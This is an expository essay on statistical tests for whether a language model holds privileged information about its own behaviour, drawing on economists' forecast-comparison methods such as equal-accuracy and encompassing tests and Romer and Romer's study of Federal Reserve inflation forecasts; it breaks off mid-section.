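# Statistical methods for showing a model has privileged information about itself

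## What it means for a model to hold information about itself that others lack

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A user can ask a model how it would answer some question, then ask it that question separately and compare the prediction with the answer. Since 2024 researchers have used such comparisons to study whether language models have *privileged access* to themselves. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, where it means the special way in which people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from evidence.

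An accurate self-description is not enough to show privileged access, because someone else might have described the model just as well. Researchers therefore usually train a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, have both predict what the first will do on new prompts, and compare the predictions. Results so far are mixed. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly about how two sets of predictions must differ to show that one predictor had information the other lacked. Economists have long faced the same problem when comparing forecasts of output and inflation, and two families of their tests can be used here.

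### An even or an odd number

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models short tasks, such as giving the next number in the sequence 1, 4, 6. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to predict whether its output would be even or odd if it were given this task. If the model had continued the sequence with 2, "even" was the correct prediction.

The question is about a property of the output rather than the output itself, because a model asked "what would your output be?" could ignore the preamble and continue the sequence, which takes no self-knowledge. The model also had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so it could not write down a number first and then check whether it was even.

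The *target model* is the model whose behaviour is being predicted. Let *y* be the outcome, coded 1 if the target model's number is even and 0 if it is odd. The *self-prediction* *s* is the target model's forecast of *y*. The *cross-prediction* *c* is a forecast of *y* by a different model, the *cross-predictor*. Either forecast can be a binary 0 or 1, or a probability such as 0.7.

A high score for *s* means little by itself. If the target model gives even numbers 80% of the time, anyone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time. A more observant outsider could do better using *public information*, meaning anything about the outcome that can be learned from the prompt or from records of the target's past behaviour. For example, the target might nearly always follow a run of even numbers with another even number. The target may well use the same regularities to predict itself,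 and to that extent its success isn't evidence of privileged information.

### Two definitions of privileged access

Binder and colleagues define introspection as follows. A model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly when asked, while a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. In their examples, "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not count, because many models would report it. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably does not count either, even when it is true, since the training data or the prompt is likely to contain the name. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on M1's training. If M1 received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. If M1 received none, it must have got the fact from some other source, which the definition does not specify.

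In the experiments, M2 had examples of M1's behaviour rather than all of M1's training data. Binder and colleagues assume that the examples are roughly as good for the purpose.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, limit the outsider by cost. On their proposal, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party. They were answering a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, on which a correct description of an internal state is enough, provided that the state is a cause of the description. Song and colleagues object with a story about a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, and shows them the reading. The person correctly reports a fever,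 and the fever did cause the report, but anybody else could have read the same thermometer. (The objection bears directly on their own experiments, in which models guess the randomness setting that produced a text.)

Both definitions have a problem when the fact in question is the model's own next answer. An outsider can most easily find out whether the target will continue 1, 4, 6 with an even number by giving it the sequence and seeing what it answers. This takes about as much computation as eliciting the self-prediction, and it is more reliable. Read strictly, the cost definition would then rule out privileged access for every self-prediction of this kind, however good, if the outsider may query the target. The training-data definition has a different weakness. A model's weights result from its training data, the training procedure and some random choices, so a powerful enough M2 could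 in principle work out much of M1's behavior from the data.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, remarks in a footnote that privileged information is harder to define precisely for digital systems, which can be replicated, than for humans. He mentions two ways to address this, either giving the observer less computation or withholding information such as the initial weights or the order of the training data.

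I think the lesson is that a claim of privileged information is unfinished until it names the outsiders.

 

*Privileged information* is information about the target model that its self-predictions contain but a specified class of outside predictors cannot obtain. In the standard experiment, these predictors are models that may train on records of the target's behaviour but may not run the target on the test prompt or inspect its weights.

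A model can also have privileged information about itself without introspecting in the full sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat such information as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They point out that a language model computes everything from its internal states, including its judgment of whether a film review is favourable, and nobody takes that judgment as a sign that the model is monitoring itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, and that this access need not involve any awareness of their own processing. The statistical tests address only whether a model has the information, not how it got it.

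### Why the observer has to be limited

Binder and colleagues took the target's answers at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the token it scores highest. The prompt and the weights then determine both *y* and *s*, apart from small numerical differences between runs. An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power could calculate the answer, and would learn nothing from the self-prediction.

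Standard information theory is an awkward fit for the idea that a model holds information about itself that others lack. Shannon's mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, regardless of how hard the inference is. By that measure, a model's prediction about itself at temperature 0 carries no information once the prompt and weights are given.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a limited one. Let V be the set of prediction rules open to the observer. For each rule *f* in V, take the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*), a penalty that grows as the rule assigns less probability to what actually happens. The smallest average penalty that any rule in V can reach is the uncertainty that remains for this observer:

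H_V(Y | X) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log *f*[*x*](*y*)]

The *usable information* in X about Y is the amount by which access to X lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the observer receives nothing. If V contains every possible rule, usable information reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

The main illustration is an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computation can decrypt it, so to that observer the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. An ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's definition. Something similar might happen inside a target model. While processing the prompt, the model may compute something close to its eventual answer. The prompt and weights already determine this intermediate result,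 but computing it would put it in a form that a limited predictor can use.

Privileged information depends on how much *s* adds once the observer has *c*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information for such questions. Here it would be H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, S), the drop in uncertainty when the self-prediction is added to the cross-prediction. Xu and colleagues also show that if V contains only linear formulas with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information becomes the variance that a linear regression explains. An ordinary regression of *y* on the two forecasts therefore measures usable information for an observer restricted to linear formulas.

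### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that there is no effect, and rejects it when the data would be very surprising if it were true. The two families of forecast tests have different null hypotheses.

**Equal accuracy.** Choose a measure of loss, such as the squared error. For each test item *i*, the *loss differential* is the cross-predictor's loss minus the target model's loss:

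*d*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² − (*y*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

A positive value means that the self-prediction was closer. The null hypothesis is that *d* is zero on average. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of it in 1995, which divides the mean of *d* by its standard error:

DM = mean(*d*) / SE(mean(*d*))

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects the null at the 5% level when |DM| exceeds about 1.96.

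Suppose both models predict just "even" or "odd" for each of 1,000 sequences. Both are right or both are wrong on 800 sequences, only the self-prediction is right on 120, and only the cross-prediction is right on 80. The mean of *d* is 0.04, its standard error is about 0.014, and DM is about 2.8. The target model is more accurate by four percentage points, and chance alone would seldom produce such a gap.

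In economic data, the standard error is hard to estimate because forecast errors in neighbouring quarters tend to be similar. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the usual correction can produce a negative variance when samples are small and forecasts reach far ahead. The correction is unnecessary for unrelated prompts, and with Harvey et al.'s small-sample adjustment the statistic becomes the paired *t*-statistic. If prompts share a template or a source, the standard error has to account for that dependence.

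The test also works for probabilities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) sets it out for any *proper* scoring rule, one under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. An example is the Brier score, which is the squared error on a 0-or-1 outcome.

**Encompassing.** One forecast *encompasses* another if adding the other to it does not improve prediction. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to work by Chong and Hendry in 1986. The basic tool is a regression of the outcome on both forecasts:

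*y* = *a* + *k*·*c* + *b*·*s* + error

The null hypothesis is *b* = 0, which means that the self-prediction adds nothing, in a linear formula, to the constant and the cross-prediction.

Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used this regression to compare commercial and academic forecasts of American output. If neither forecast contains useful information, *k* and *b* should both be zero. If each contains information the other lacks, both should differ from zero. If the two forecasts contain exactly the same information, they are perfectly correlated, and the regression cannot estimate *k* and *b* separately.

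Some earlier versions of the regression forced *k* and *b* to sum to one, or left out the constant *a*. Fair and Shiller do neither, because two worthless forecasts should both get a weight of zero, which is impossible if the weights must sum to one. Without a constant, worthless forecasts can also get weight merely because the outcome has a non-zero average, as it does when 80% of the answers are even. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) uses a stricter test of whether *k* equals one and *b* equals zero together. This is too strict for privileged information, because an overconfident cross-prediction could move *k* away from one and fail the test, whatever the self-prediction contained.

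The result to look for is a positive *b*, because *b* can be negative even when the self-prediction contains nothing that the cross-prediction lacks. Fair and Shiller describe an outcome X₁ + X₂ with two forecasts, one equal to X₁ and the other to X₁ + X₂/3. The best combination puts a weight of 3 on the second forecast and −2 on the first, which only cancels the extra X₁. If the self-prediction were the first forecast and the cross-prediction the second, *b* would be −2.

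### Three small cases

A forecast's accuracy can be completely unrelated to how much information it adds, as a little algebra shows. Let the outcome now be a number, *y* = *u* + *v*, where *u* is public information and *u* and *v* are independent with mean zero. The mean squared error of a forecast is then the variance of the part of *y* it misses.

| | Cross-prediction | Self-prediction | Error of *c* | Error of *s* | *k* | *b* | Anything private in *s*? |
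|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | *u* (variance 1) | *v* (variance 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Large public part | *u* (variance 4) | *v* (variance 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Noisy outsider | *u* + noise (variance 0.5) | *u* (variance 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Suppose the cross-predictor has only *u* and the target model has only *v*. Both mean squared errors are 1, so the average loss differential is zero and the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true. Yet the two forecasts have nothing in common. Their sum predicts the outcome perfectly, and even their average would halve the mean squared error. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would report no sign of privileged information, even though half of the variation in the outcome was private to the target model.

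If the variance of the public part, *u*, rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the cross-prediction has an error of 1 and the self-prediction an error of 4. The self-prediction still contains the same information, and *b* is still 1. Even if the weights must sum to one, as in Harvey and colleagues' version of the test, the best combination gives the self-prediction a weight of 0.2 and cuts the error from 1 to 0.8. Fair (2018) points out in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* that an economic model's forecast can have the larger error and still contain useful independent information, which comparing error sizes cannot reveal. The same would be true of self-predictions from a language model with a faint private signal about itself and a poor grasp of the public regularities.

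*Noisy outsider.* In this case the variance of *u* is 1 again, and both forecasts draw only on *u*. The self-prediction equals *u*. The cross-prediction equals *u* plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5, perhaps because the cross-predictor had too little training. The self-prediction has an error of 1 and the cross-prediction has an error of 1.5, so the equal-accuracy test will reject with enough test items. Shrinking the noisy forecast by a third, the best correction available, only lowers its error to 1.33. The self-prediction's advantage still doesn't come from private information, because a better cross-predictor could have used *u* just as well.

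Higher accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for privileged information. The encompassing regression finds the private signal even when the cross-prediction is more accurate, but it still gives a false positive when the outsider is noisy, with *b* = 1 even though the self-prediction contains nothing private.

A better statistic computed from *y*, *c* and *s* would not solve the problem of the noisy outsider. If *u* were private and no permitted outsider could obtain more than a blurred version of it, the self-prediction would carry privileged information, but those three columns would look exactly the same. The two situations differ in how well other outsiders could have done, which the columns don't record. This is also why the word "any" in the definition by Song and colleagues is so hard to satisfy, since an experiment tries only one or a few cross-predictors.

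The inference is valid under one condition, which is that the cross-prediction makes the best possible use of all public information. Lerch and colleagues call such a forecast *ideal* relative to that information. In that case, *c* would be the expected value of *y* given everything public, and any self-prediction built from public information alone would get a weight of exactly zero. A non-zero *b* would therefore have to come from something the outsiders did not have. A more accurate self-prediction would be just as conclusive, because no forecast built from public information could beat *c*, though the equal-accuracy test would still fail to detect private signals as weak as the one in the case with the large public part. Nobody can certify that a trained cross-predictor is ideal, but a researcher can make it stronger, with more data or a more capable model, and see whether *b* shrinks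 towards zero.

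## The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

When the US Federal Reserve raises its short-term interest rate, long-term rates usually rise too. This puzzled economists in the 1990s, because tighter policy should eventually reduce inflation, and lower expected inflation should reduce long-term rates. One explanation was that investors took a rate rise as a sign that the Fed had seen bad news about inflation, which requires the Fed to know things about inflation that investors don't. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, tested whether the Fed had such knowledge. Their study is the best-known use of an encompassing regression to look for private information, and economists have argued since about what it detected.

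### The Green Book and its rivals

Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, the Fed's staff write a set of economic forecasts called the Green Book. The Fed keeps it confidential for five years. Romer and Romer had the forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991, which typically reached five or six quarters ahead. They focused on the forecasts of inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index that covers all of national output.

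Romer and Romer compared the Federal Reserve's forecasts with those from three commercial sources. Blue Chip Economic Indicators surveys about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms around the fifth of each month and publishes a consensus forecast, which was available from 1980. Data Resources, Inc. (DRI) sold its own forecasts, available from 1970. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) has collected forecasts once a quarter since 1968, and they used the median. They preferred commercial forecasts to surveys of the general public because commercial forecasters have a financial reason to be accurate.

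### Predicting the other forecaster's mistakes

Let *y* be inflation in some future quarter, *c* the commercial forecast of it and *f* the Fed's forecast from the same month. Romer and Romer regressed the commercial forecaster's error on the gap between the two forecasts:

*y* − *c* = *a* + *b*(*f* − *c*) + error

If commercial forecasters already make good use of everything the Fed knows, the gap should not help to predict their mistakes, and *b* should be zero. Adding *c* to both sides gives

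*y* = *a* + (1 − *b*)*c* + *b*·*f* + error

which is an encompassing regression whose weights must sum to one. Suppose DRI expects inflation of 4%, the Fed expects 5%, and *a* is zero. With *b* = 0.5 the best estimate is 4.5%. With *b* = 1 it is 5%, and anyone who has the Fed's forecast can throw DRI's away. With *b* = 1.5 it is 5.5%, so the best use of DRI's forecast is to move away from it, past the Fed's.

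Romer and Romer estimated *b* separately for each horizon and each rival. The numbers in brackets are *t*-statistics, each of which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level.

| Quarters ahead | Blue Chip | DRI | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 (1.44) | 0.62 (3.59) | 0.59 (4.04) |
| 1 | 0.60 (3.66) | 1.04 (5.66) | 1.10 (5.63) |
| 2 | 0.97 (5.07) | 1.01 (4.93) | 1.14 (4.86) |
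| 3 | 0.95 (4.20) | 1.24 (4.23) | 1.45 (5.81) |
| 4 | 1.00 (3.23) | 1.53 (3.66) | 1.73 (5.19) |
| 5 | 0.95 (5.09) | 1.64 (3.78) | – |
| 6 | 0.84 (3.52) | 1.43 (3.85) | – |
| 7 | – | 1.53 (4.77) | – |

The estimates beyond the current quarter are all significant and typically lie between 1 and 1.5, though those for Blue Chip never exceed 1.

The correction for similar errors in neighbouring quarters must cover more quarters when the forecasts reach further ahead. A jump in oil prices this summer would throw off the year-ahead forecasts made last autumn, last winter and this spring. Romer and Romer therefore allowed for correlation over *i* + 1 quarters for a forecast reaching *i* quarters ahead, or five quarters for a year-ahead forecast.

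They asked whether a commercial forecaster would do better after seeing the Fed's forecast, so they chose not to compare the overall accuracy of the Fed's and commercial forecasts.

If the weights must sum to one and commercial forecasts swing too widely, any steadier series will get a positive *b*, even one that never changes, because mixing it in damps the swings. But the result does not depend on this restriction. Romer and Romer left the weights free in the published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), and the weight on the Fed's inflation forecast was still close to one and the weight on the commercial forecast close to zero, according to *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2023).

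### Better informed or better staffed

The result does not seem to come from the Fed forecasting later in the month, with more data. The Fed usually forecast later than Blue Chip, which runs its survey in the first days of the month, but earlier than DRI and the SPF, which forecast late in the month. If timing explained the result, *b* should be largest against Blue Chip, but it is smallest there. (The comparison is rough, because the Blue Chip forecasts start a decade later.) Romer and Romer also put the Fed at a disadvantage by using its forecast from the month before, and report that neither the coefficients nor the *t*-statistics fell substantially.

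Early access to government statistics is also a poor explanation. The Fed receives them at most a few days before the public. That lead should help most with forecasts for the current quarter, but the estimates are lowest for that quarter.

Romer and Romer also considered whether a single episode might have driven their results. In the early 1980s the Fed's staff correctly predicted that inflation would fall sharply under chairman Paul Volcker, and commercial forecasters did not. When Romer and Romer left out the period from October 1979 to December 1984, the coefficients stayed around one and significant at the 1% level.

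They also tested the Fed's forecast against all three rivals together, using data from 1980 on. For the current quarter, the Fed's forecast now added essentially nothing. Its weight was about 0.7 for the next quarter and close to one for longer horizons. The Fed therefore kept most of its advantage even against the pooled rivals, which are a stronger outside comparison than any one of them alone.

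Romer and Romer thought the Fed's advantage most likely came from its staff being "simply better at processing and interpreting information", since the Fed spends far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial forecaster. On that account, the commercial forecasters had much the same facts but learned less from them, like the noisy outsider described earlier. Romer and Romer showed that the Fed had information its rivals did not use. That information would be privileged only if the rivals could not have obtained it, and DRI might have closed the gap with a bigger research department.

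### A forecaster that sets interest rates

Unlike other forecasters, the Fed also partly controls what it predicts. Its interest-rate decisions affect inflation, and its staff may know more than outsiders about what it will decide.

Romer and Romer gave two arguments against this explanation. The first is that monetary policy takes at least three or four quarters to have much effect on inflation, yet the Fed's forecast was already useful one or two quarters ahead. This argument is good at short horizons, but it does not cover the year-ahead forecasts, where the coefficients against DRI and the SPF were among the largest.

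Romer and Romer also argued from the direction of policy. If the staff predicted unusually high inflation because they knew that rate cuts were coming, the Fed should then have cut rates. If they had instead picked up bad news about the economy, it should have raised them. Romer and Romer found that when the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones, which fits the second explanation. The evidence was weaker than in the main regressions, with eight of 34 *t*-statistics above two.

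The published result also depended on the sample period. Faust, Swanson and Wright (2004), in *Do Federal Reserve Policy Surprises Reveal Superior Information about the Economy?*, reproduced it for 1984 to 1991, but when they started the sample in 1985, the coefficient was no longer significant at any horizon. Much of the result had come from the autumn of 1984, when the Fed cut its rate from 11.25% to 8.5% while its staff correctly forecast lower inflation than private forecasters did.

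Guisinger and colleagues examined the own-policy explanation more directly. The Fed's staff take an assumed path of interest rates as given when they forecast inflation, while outsiders have to guess the path. To remove this advantage, they replaced the Fed's forecast with the part of it that they could predict from private forecasts available at the time. The Fed's forecasts then no longer encompassed those of Blue Chip. As they acknowledge, this substitution can also remove anything else that only the staff knew, so they also examined periods in which Eurodollar futures prices implied the same path of interest rates that the staff had assumed. In those periods the Fed seemed to have no informational advantage. Even so, they attribute only 20 to 30 percent of the difference in mean squared error to monetary policy.

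The cleanest way to rule out a forecaster's influence on the outcome is to use outcomes it can no longer change. The government publishes consumer prices for May in the middle of June, so an interest-rate decision in early June cannot affect them. Faust and colleagues used Federal Reserve decisions from October 1988 to June 2003 that fell between the end of a month and the publication of that month's statistics. They measured how much each decision surprised the market using futures prices, then tested whether adding the surprise improved forecasts of nine economic statistics by Wrightson Associates, a financial newsletter publisher.

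Surprises in the Fed's rate decisions did not improve on Wrightson's forecasts for eight of the nine statistics. The exception was industrial production, which came in about 0.25% lower than Wrightson had forecast when the Fed cut rates by a quarter of a point more than expected. The Fed compiles that statistic itself, so an advantage is plausible, but the relationship was not significant once Faust and colleagues left out decisions taken between scheduled meetings. They also checked that their method could detect information when it was there, and found, for instance, that surprises in the monthly employment figures clearly improved forecasts of industrial production.

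Faust and colleagues tested whether the Fed's decisions reveal superior information, and they say explicitly that they did not test whether the Fed has such information. A forecaster can know more than its rivals without revealing it through its actions.

The own-policy explanation was a problem for economists because they wanted to learn what the Fed knew about the economy, not about its own plans. In a study of self-prediction, however, researchers want to find out whether a language model knows what it is going to do. They need to rule out the possibility that the model makes its prediction come true. If the target model predicts "even" and can still read that prediction when it continues the sequence, it can choose an even number to match. Binder and colleagues prevented this by asking for the prediction in a separate conversation.

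### An advantage that faded

Romer and Romer's data ended in 1991. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) added ten more years and compared the Fed's forecasts with the SPF's, leaving both weights free. R² is the share of the variation in inflation that the two forecasts explain together.

| Quarters ahead | Fed's weight, 1974–91 | Fed's weight, 1992–2001 | R², 1974–91 | R², 1992–2001 |
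|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

In the earlier period, all five weights are significant at the 1% level. In the later period, the current-quarter weight remains significant, but the weights at three and four quarters do not. They may have lost significance only because the later sample is small, at 40 quarters. D'Agostino and Whelan therefore repeated the year-ahead regression over every ten-year window. The Fed's *t*-statistic fell steadily in windows centred after the early 1990s. The standard errors hardly changed, so the weight itself must have fallen.

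Their figures imply that the Fed's year-ahead inflation forecasts were still more accurate in 1992–2001, with a mean squared error of about 0.71 against 1.10 for the SPF. A more accurate forecaster can still get little weight in the regression if its rival is consistently too high or too low, because the constant *a* corrects the rival's steady bias. The R² of 0.10 indicates that here too neither forecast followed the ups and downs of inflation at all well.

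D'Agostino and Whelan suggest two reasons for the change, both concerning what outsiders knew. By the 1990s the Fed had convinced the public that it would keep inflation low, so its staff no longer knew better than outsiders how much inflation the committee would tolerate. In February 1994 the Fed also began announcing its decisions, and it later began explaining them. A large staff still helps with forecasting the current quarter, which requires tracking details such as changes in state sales taxes and rebates on new cars. Staff size alone would not explain why the Fed's advantage faded for year-ahead forecasts but lasted for current-quarter ones.

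Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019) used data from 1984 to 2015 in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* and found that the short-range advantage weakened too. They ran the regression on rolling windows of 60 meetings and took the largest *t*-statistic from any window. Because the largest of many *t*-statistics will often exceed 2 by luck, they compared it with a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of windows searched. The Fed's forecasts of inflation and output growth for the current and next quarter had once added information, but this advantage deteriorated in the early 2000s. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, only the Fed's current-quarter forecasts kept an advantage throughout the period. A separate test for sudden breaks dated one of the changes for inflation to late 2002 or 2003, though the 90% confidence interval for the current quarter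 runs from August 2000 to August 2005. Hoesch and colleagues link this break to August 2003, when the Fed began to include guidance about future policy in its statements.

Later forecasts can draw on newer data, so the Fed's advantage could have appeared to weaken if its forecasts had gradually stopped coming out later than Blue Chip's. In their online appendix, Hoesch and colleagues show that the Fed's forecast came after Blue Chip's for 210 meetings and on the same day or earlier for 46. The average delay grew to about 12 days in the mid-2000s, which should have helped the Fed. The weakening remained when they always used a Blue Chip forecast published before the Fed's, although the Fed then kept more of its recent advantage for output growth and interest rates. They write in their VoxEU summary that the advantage has disappeared, but in the abstract of their 2023 article they describe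 the evidence for it only as "substantially weaker".

The Fed's staff may have little forecasting advantage left. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, 2026) compares 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation over the coming year, made between 1980 and 2019, with Blue Chip forecasts. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for a simple average of the two. A test of equal accuracy would have almost no difference to detect, yet these three errors imply that the best weighted average would put a weight of about 0.4 on the staff forecast. That weight doesn't necessarily mean the staff had private information, because averaging also improves accuracy when two forecasters use the same public information but make partly independent mistakes.

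### What a self-prediction study would have to build

Romer and Romer could use an existing record, the Green Book, which was completed before the outcomes and which no commercial forecaster could read for five years. A researcher studying a language model has to create such a record by collecting the model's self-predictions before anyone scores the answers and keeping them out of the cross-predictor's training data.

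Romer and Romer also didn't have to create the forecasters they compared with the Fed. Dozens of firms, with their own methods and their own money at stake, had already been trying to forecast inflation as well as they could. In a self-prediction study, the researcher usually trains the cross-predictor, and a weak one makes the finding more striking. Using several different kinds of cross-predictor, preferably built by people who want to beat the target model, would come closer to Romer and Romer's comparison. The researcher does have the advantage of being able to retrain a cross-predictor on more data and test it again, whereas Romer and Romer couldn't test how well DRI would have forecast inflation in the 1970s with a larger staff.

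Finally, a government agency measured inflation, and both sides accepted its figures. Economists still had to choose which version to use, because the agency revises them. D'Agostino and Whelan used the figure published two quarters later, while Hoesch and colleagues used the first release and then checked the revised figures. Researchers testing a language model face a similar choice when the prediction is that the target model will "answer cautiously", though not when it is whether a number will be even or odd. They must define "cautiously" before seeing the answers and use a grader other than the target model.

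## Recession probabilities and the false positives of encompassing tests

Much of the behaviour that language models have to predict about themselves is a matter of yes or no, like a recession and unlike inflation, which can take any value. Recession forecasters give a probability that output will fall next quarter. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (2006, journal version 2010), Clements and Harvey adapted encompassing tests to forecasts of this kind to find out which form of the test economists should use. Their results also give further reasons why a forecast can get a positive weight without containing private information.

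### Three forms of the regression

Let *y* be 1 if there is a recession and 0 if not, and let *c* and *s* be two forecasters' probabilities. To test whether *c* encompasses *s*, economists have used three regressions:

- Free weights (Fair and Shiller): *y* = *a* + *k*·*c* + *b*·*s* + error
- Weights that sum to one: *y* = *a* + (1 − *b*)·*c* + *b*·*s* + error
- A weight of one on *c* (Chong and Hendry): *y* = *a* + *c* + *b*·*s* + error

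In each form, the null hypothesis is *b* = 0 and the alternative is *b* > 0. Chong and Hendry's form in effect tests whether *s* predicts the errors of *c*.

The three forms agree if *c* is well calibrated, meaning that a recession becomes ten percentage points more frequent whenever *c* rises by ten points. They can disagree if *c* is overconfident. Suppose *c* ranges from 10% to 90% while the true frequencies range only from 20% to 80%. If the weights must sum to one, *s* can get a positive *b* just because it varies less than *c* and makes the combined forecast less extreme, as could happen in Romer and Romer's regression. If *c* must have a weight of one, *b* tends to be negative, because a negative weight on *s* offsets the overconfidence to the extent that *s* resembles *c*. If *c* is underconfident, any *s* that resembles it gets a positive weight in Chong and Hendry's form. With free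 weights, *k* corrects for the miscalibration, so *b* is unaffected.

Clements and Harvey simulated forecasters who turn an economic indicator into a probability with a fixed formula, whether or not it suits the data. The resulting *c* was overconfident, and the best correction was to multiply it by 0.87. In a second version, *c* was also biased. In both versions, *s* added nothing to *c* when the weights were unrestricted, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of the simulations.

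| Regression | Overconfident, 100 forecasts | Overconfident, 500 forecasts | Also biased, 100 forecasts | Also biased, 500 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | 6.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Weights sum to one | 9.4% | 15.6% | 14.3% | 32.9% |
| Weight of one on *c* | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

With more data, the restricted tests produce false positives more often. The free regression avoids this with little loss of power. In simulations where both forecasts were useful and well fitted, it detected the contribution of *s* 62.5% of the time with 100 forecasts, compared with 49.7% when the weights had to sum to one and 57.6% when the weight on *c* was fixed at one. Language models often state probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious, so a study of self-prediction should leave the weights free.

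To calculate the free-weight test, Clements and Harvey regress *y* and *s* separately on *c* and keep the residuals. They multiply the two residuals for each forecast and test whether the average product is zero. If it is positive, *s* tends to be higher than *c* predicts when *y* is too.

### Two scores, and more than two answers

For a 0-or-1 outcome, least squares gives the weights that minimise the quadratic (Brier) score. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more. If a forecaster gives a recession a 90% chance and none occurs, the quadratic score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.3. At 99%, the quadratic score rises only to 0.98, but the logarithmic score doubles to 4.6.

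Clements and Harvey found that the two scores lead to almost the same weights when data are unlimited. In small samples, the quadratic test was more reliable. With 25 forecasts and free weights, it rejected a true null hypothesis between 5% and 6% of the time, compared with about 11% for the logarithmic test.

The logarithmic score extends more naturally to outcomes with several categories, such as a target model's choice among the answers A, B and C. Each forecast is now a list of probabilities. A researcher can mix the two lists, giving weight *w* to the self-prediction:

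(1 − *w*)·*c* + *w*·*s*

and ask whether any *w* above zero improves the average logarithmic score. There is no need to search over *w*. The average log probability is a concave function of *w*, so it can rise above its starting value only if it is rising at *w* = 0, and its slope there is

mean of *s*(*y*)/*c*(*y*) − 1

where *s*(*y*) and *c*(*y*) are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the answer that occurred. The test is whether this ratio exceeds one on average.

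Suppose *c* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the self-prediction *s* gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio *s*/*c* is 1.4 if the answer is A, 0.67 if it is B and 0.5 if it is C. If the answers really occur with the probabilities in *c*, the average ratio is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, and it would be 1 for any other *s*. For the average to exceed 1, *s* has to favour A on the items where A is more likely than *c* implies.

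The mixture has the same weakness as the regression whose weights sum to one. If *c* is underconfident, and A, B and C really occur 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, the average ratio in the example is 1.08. The self-prediction then improves on *c* only because it is more confident. A researcher can avoid this by recalibrating *c* on separate items before mixing. The result can still depend on the combination formula, since Clements and Harvey (2011) show in *Combining probability forecasts* that one set of forecasts may encompass another under one formula but not under another. A single item on which *c* gave the true answer a probability near zero can also dominate the average, so *c* needs a minimum probability, fixed in advance.

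### A positive weight for an irrelevant variable

Free weights protect against miscalibration but not against a *c* that omits a relevant variable. Clements and Harvey examined a case where the probability of a recession depends on X₁ and Z. The forecast *c* uses only X₁, and *s* uses only X₂, which has no direct effect on recessions. Both forecasters fit their formulas to the data as well as they can. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.5, and the table gives the weights that an unlimited sample would produce.

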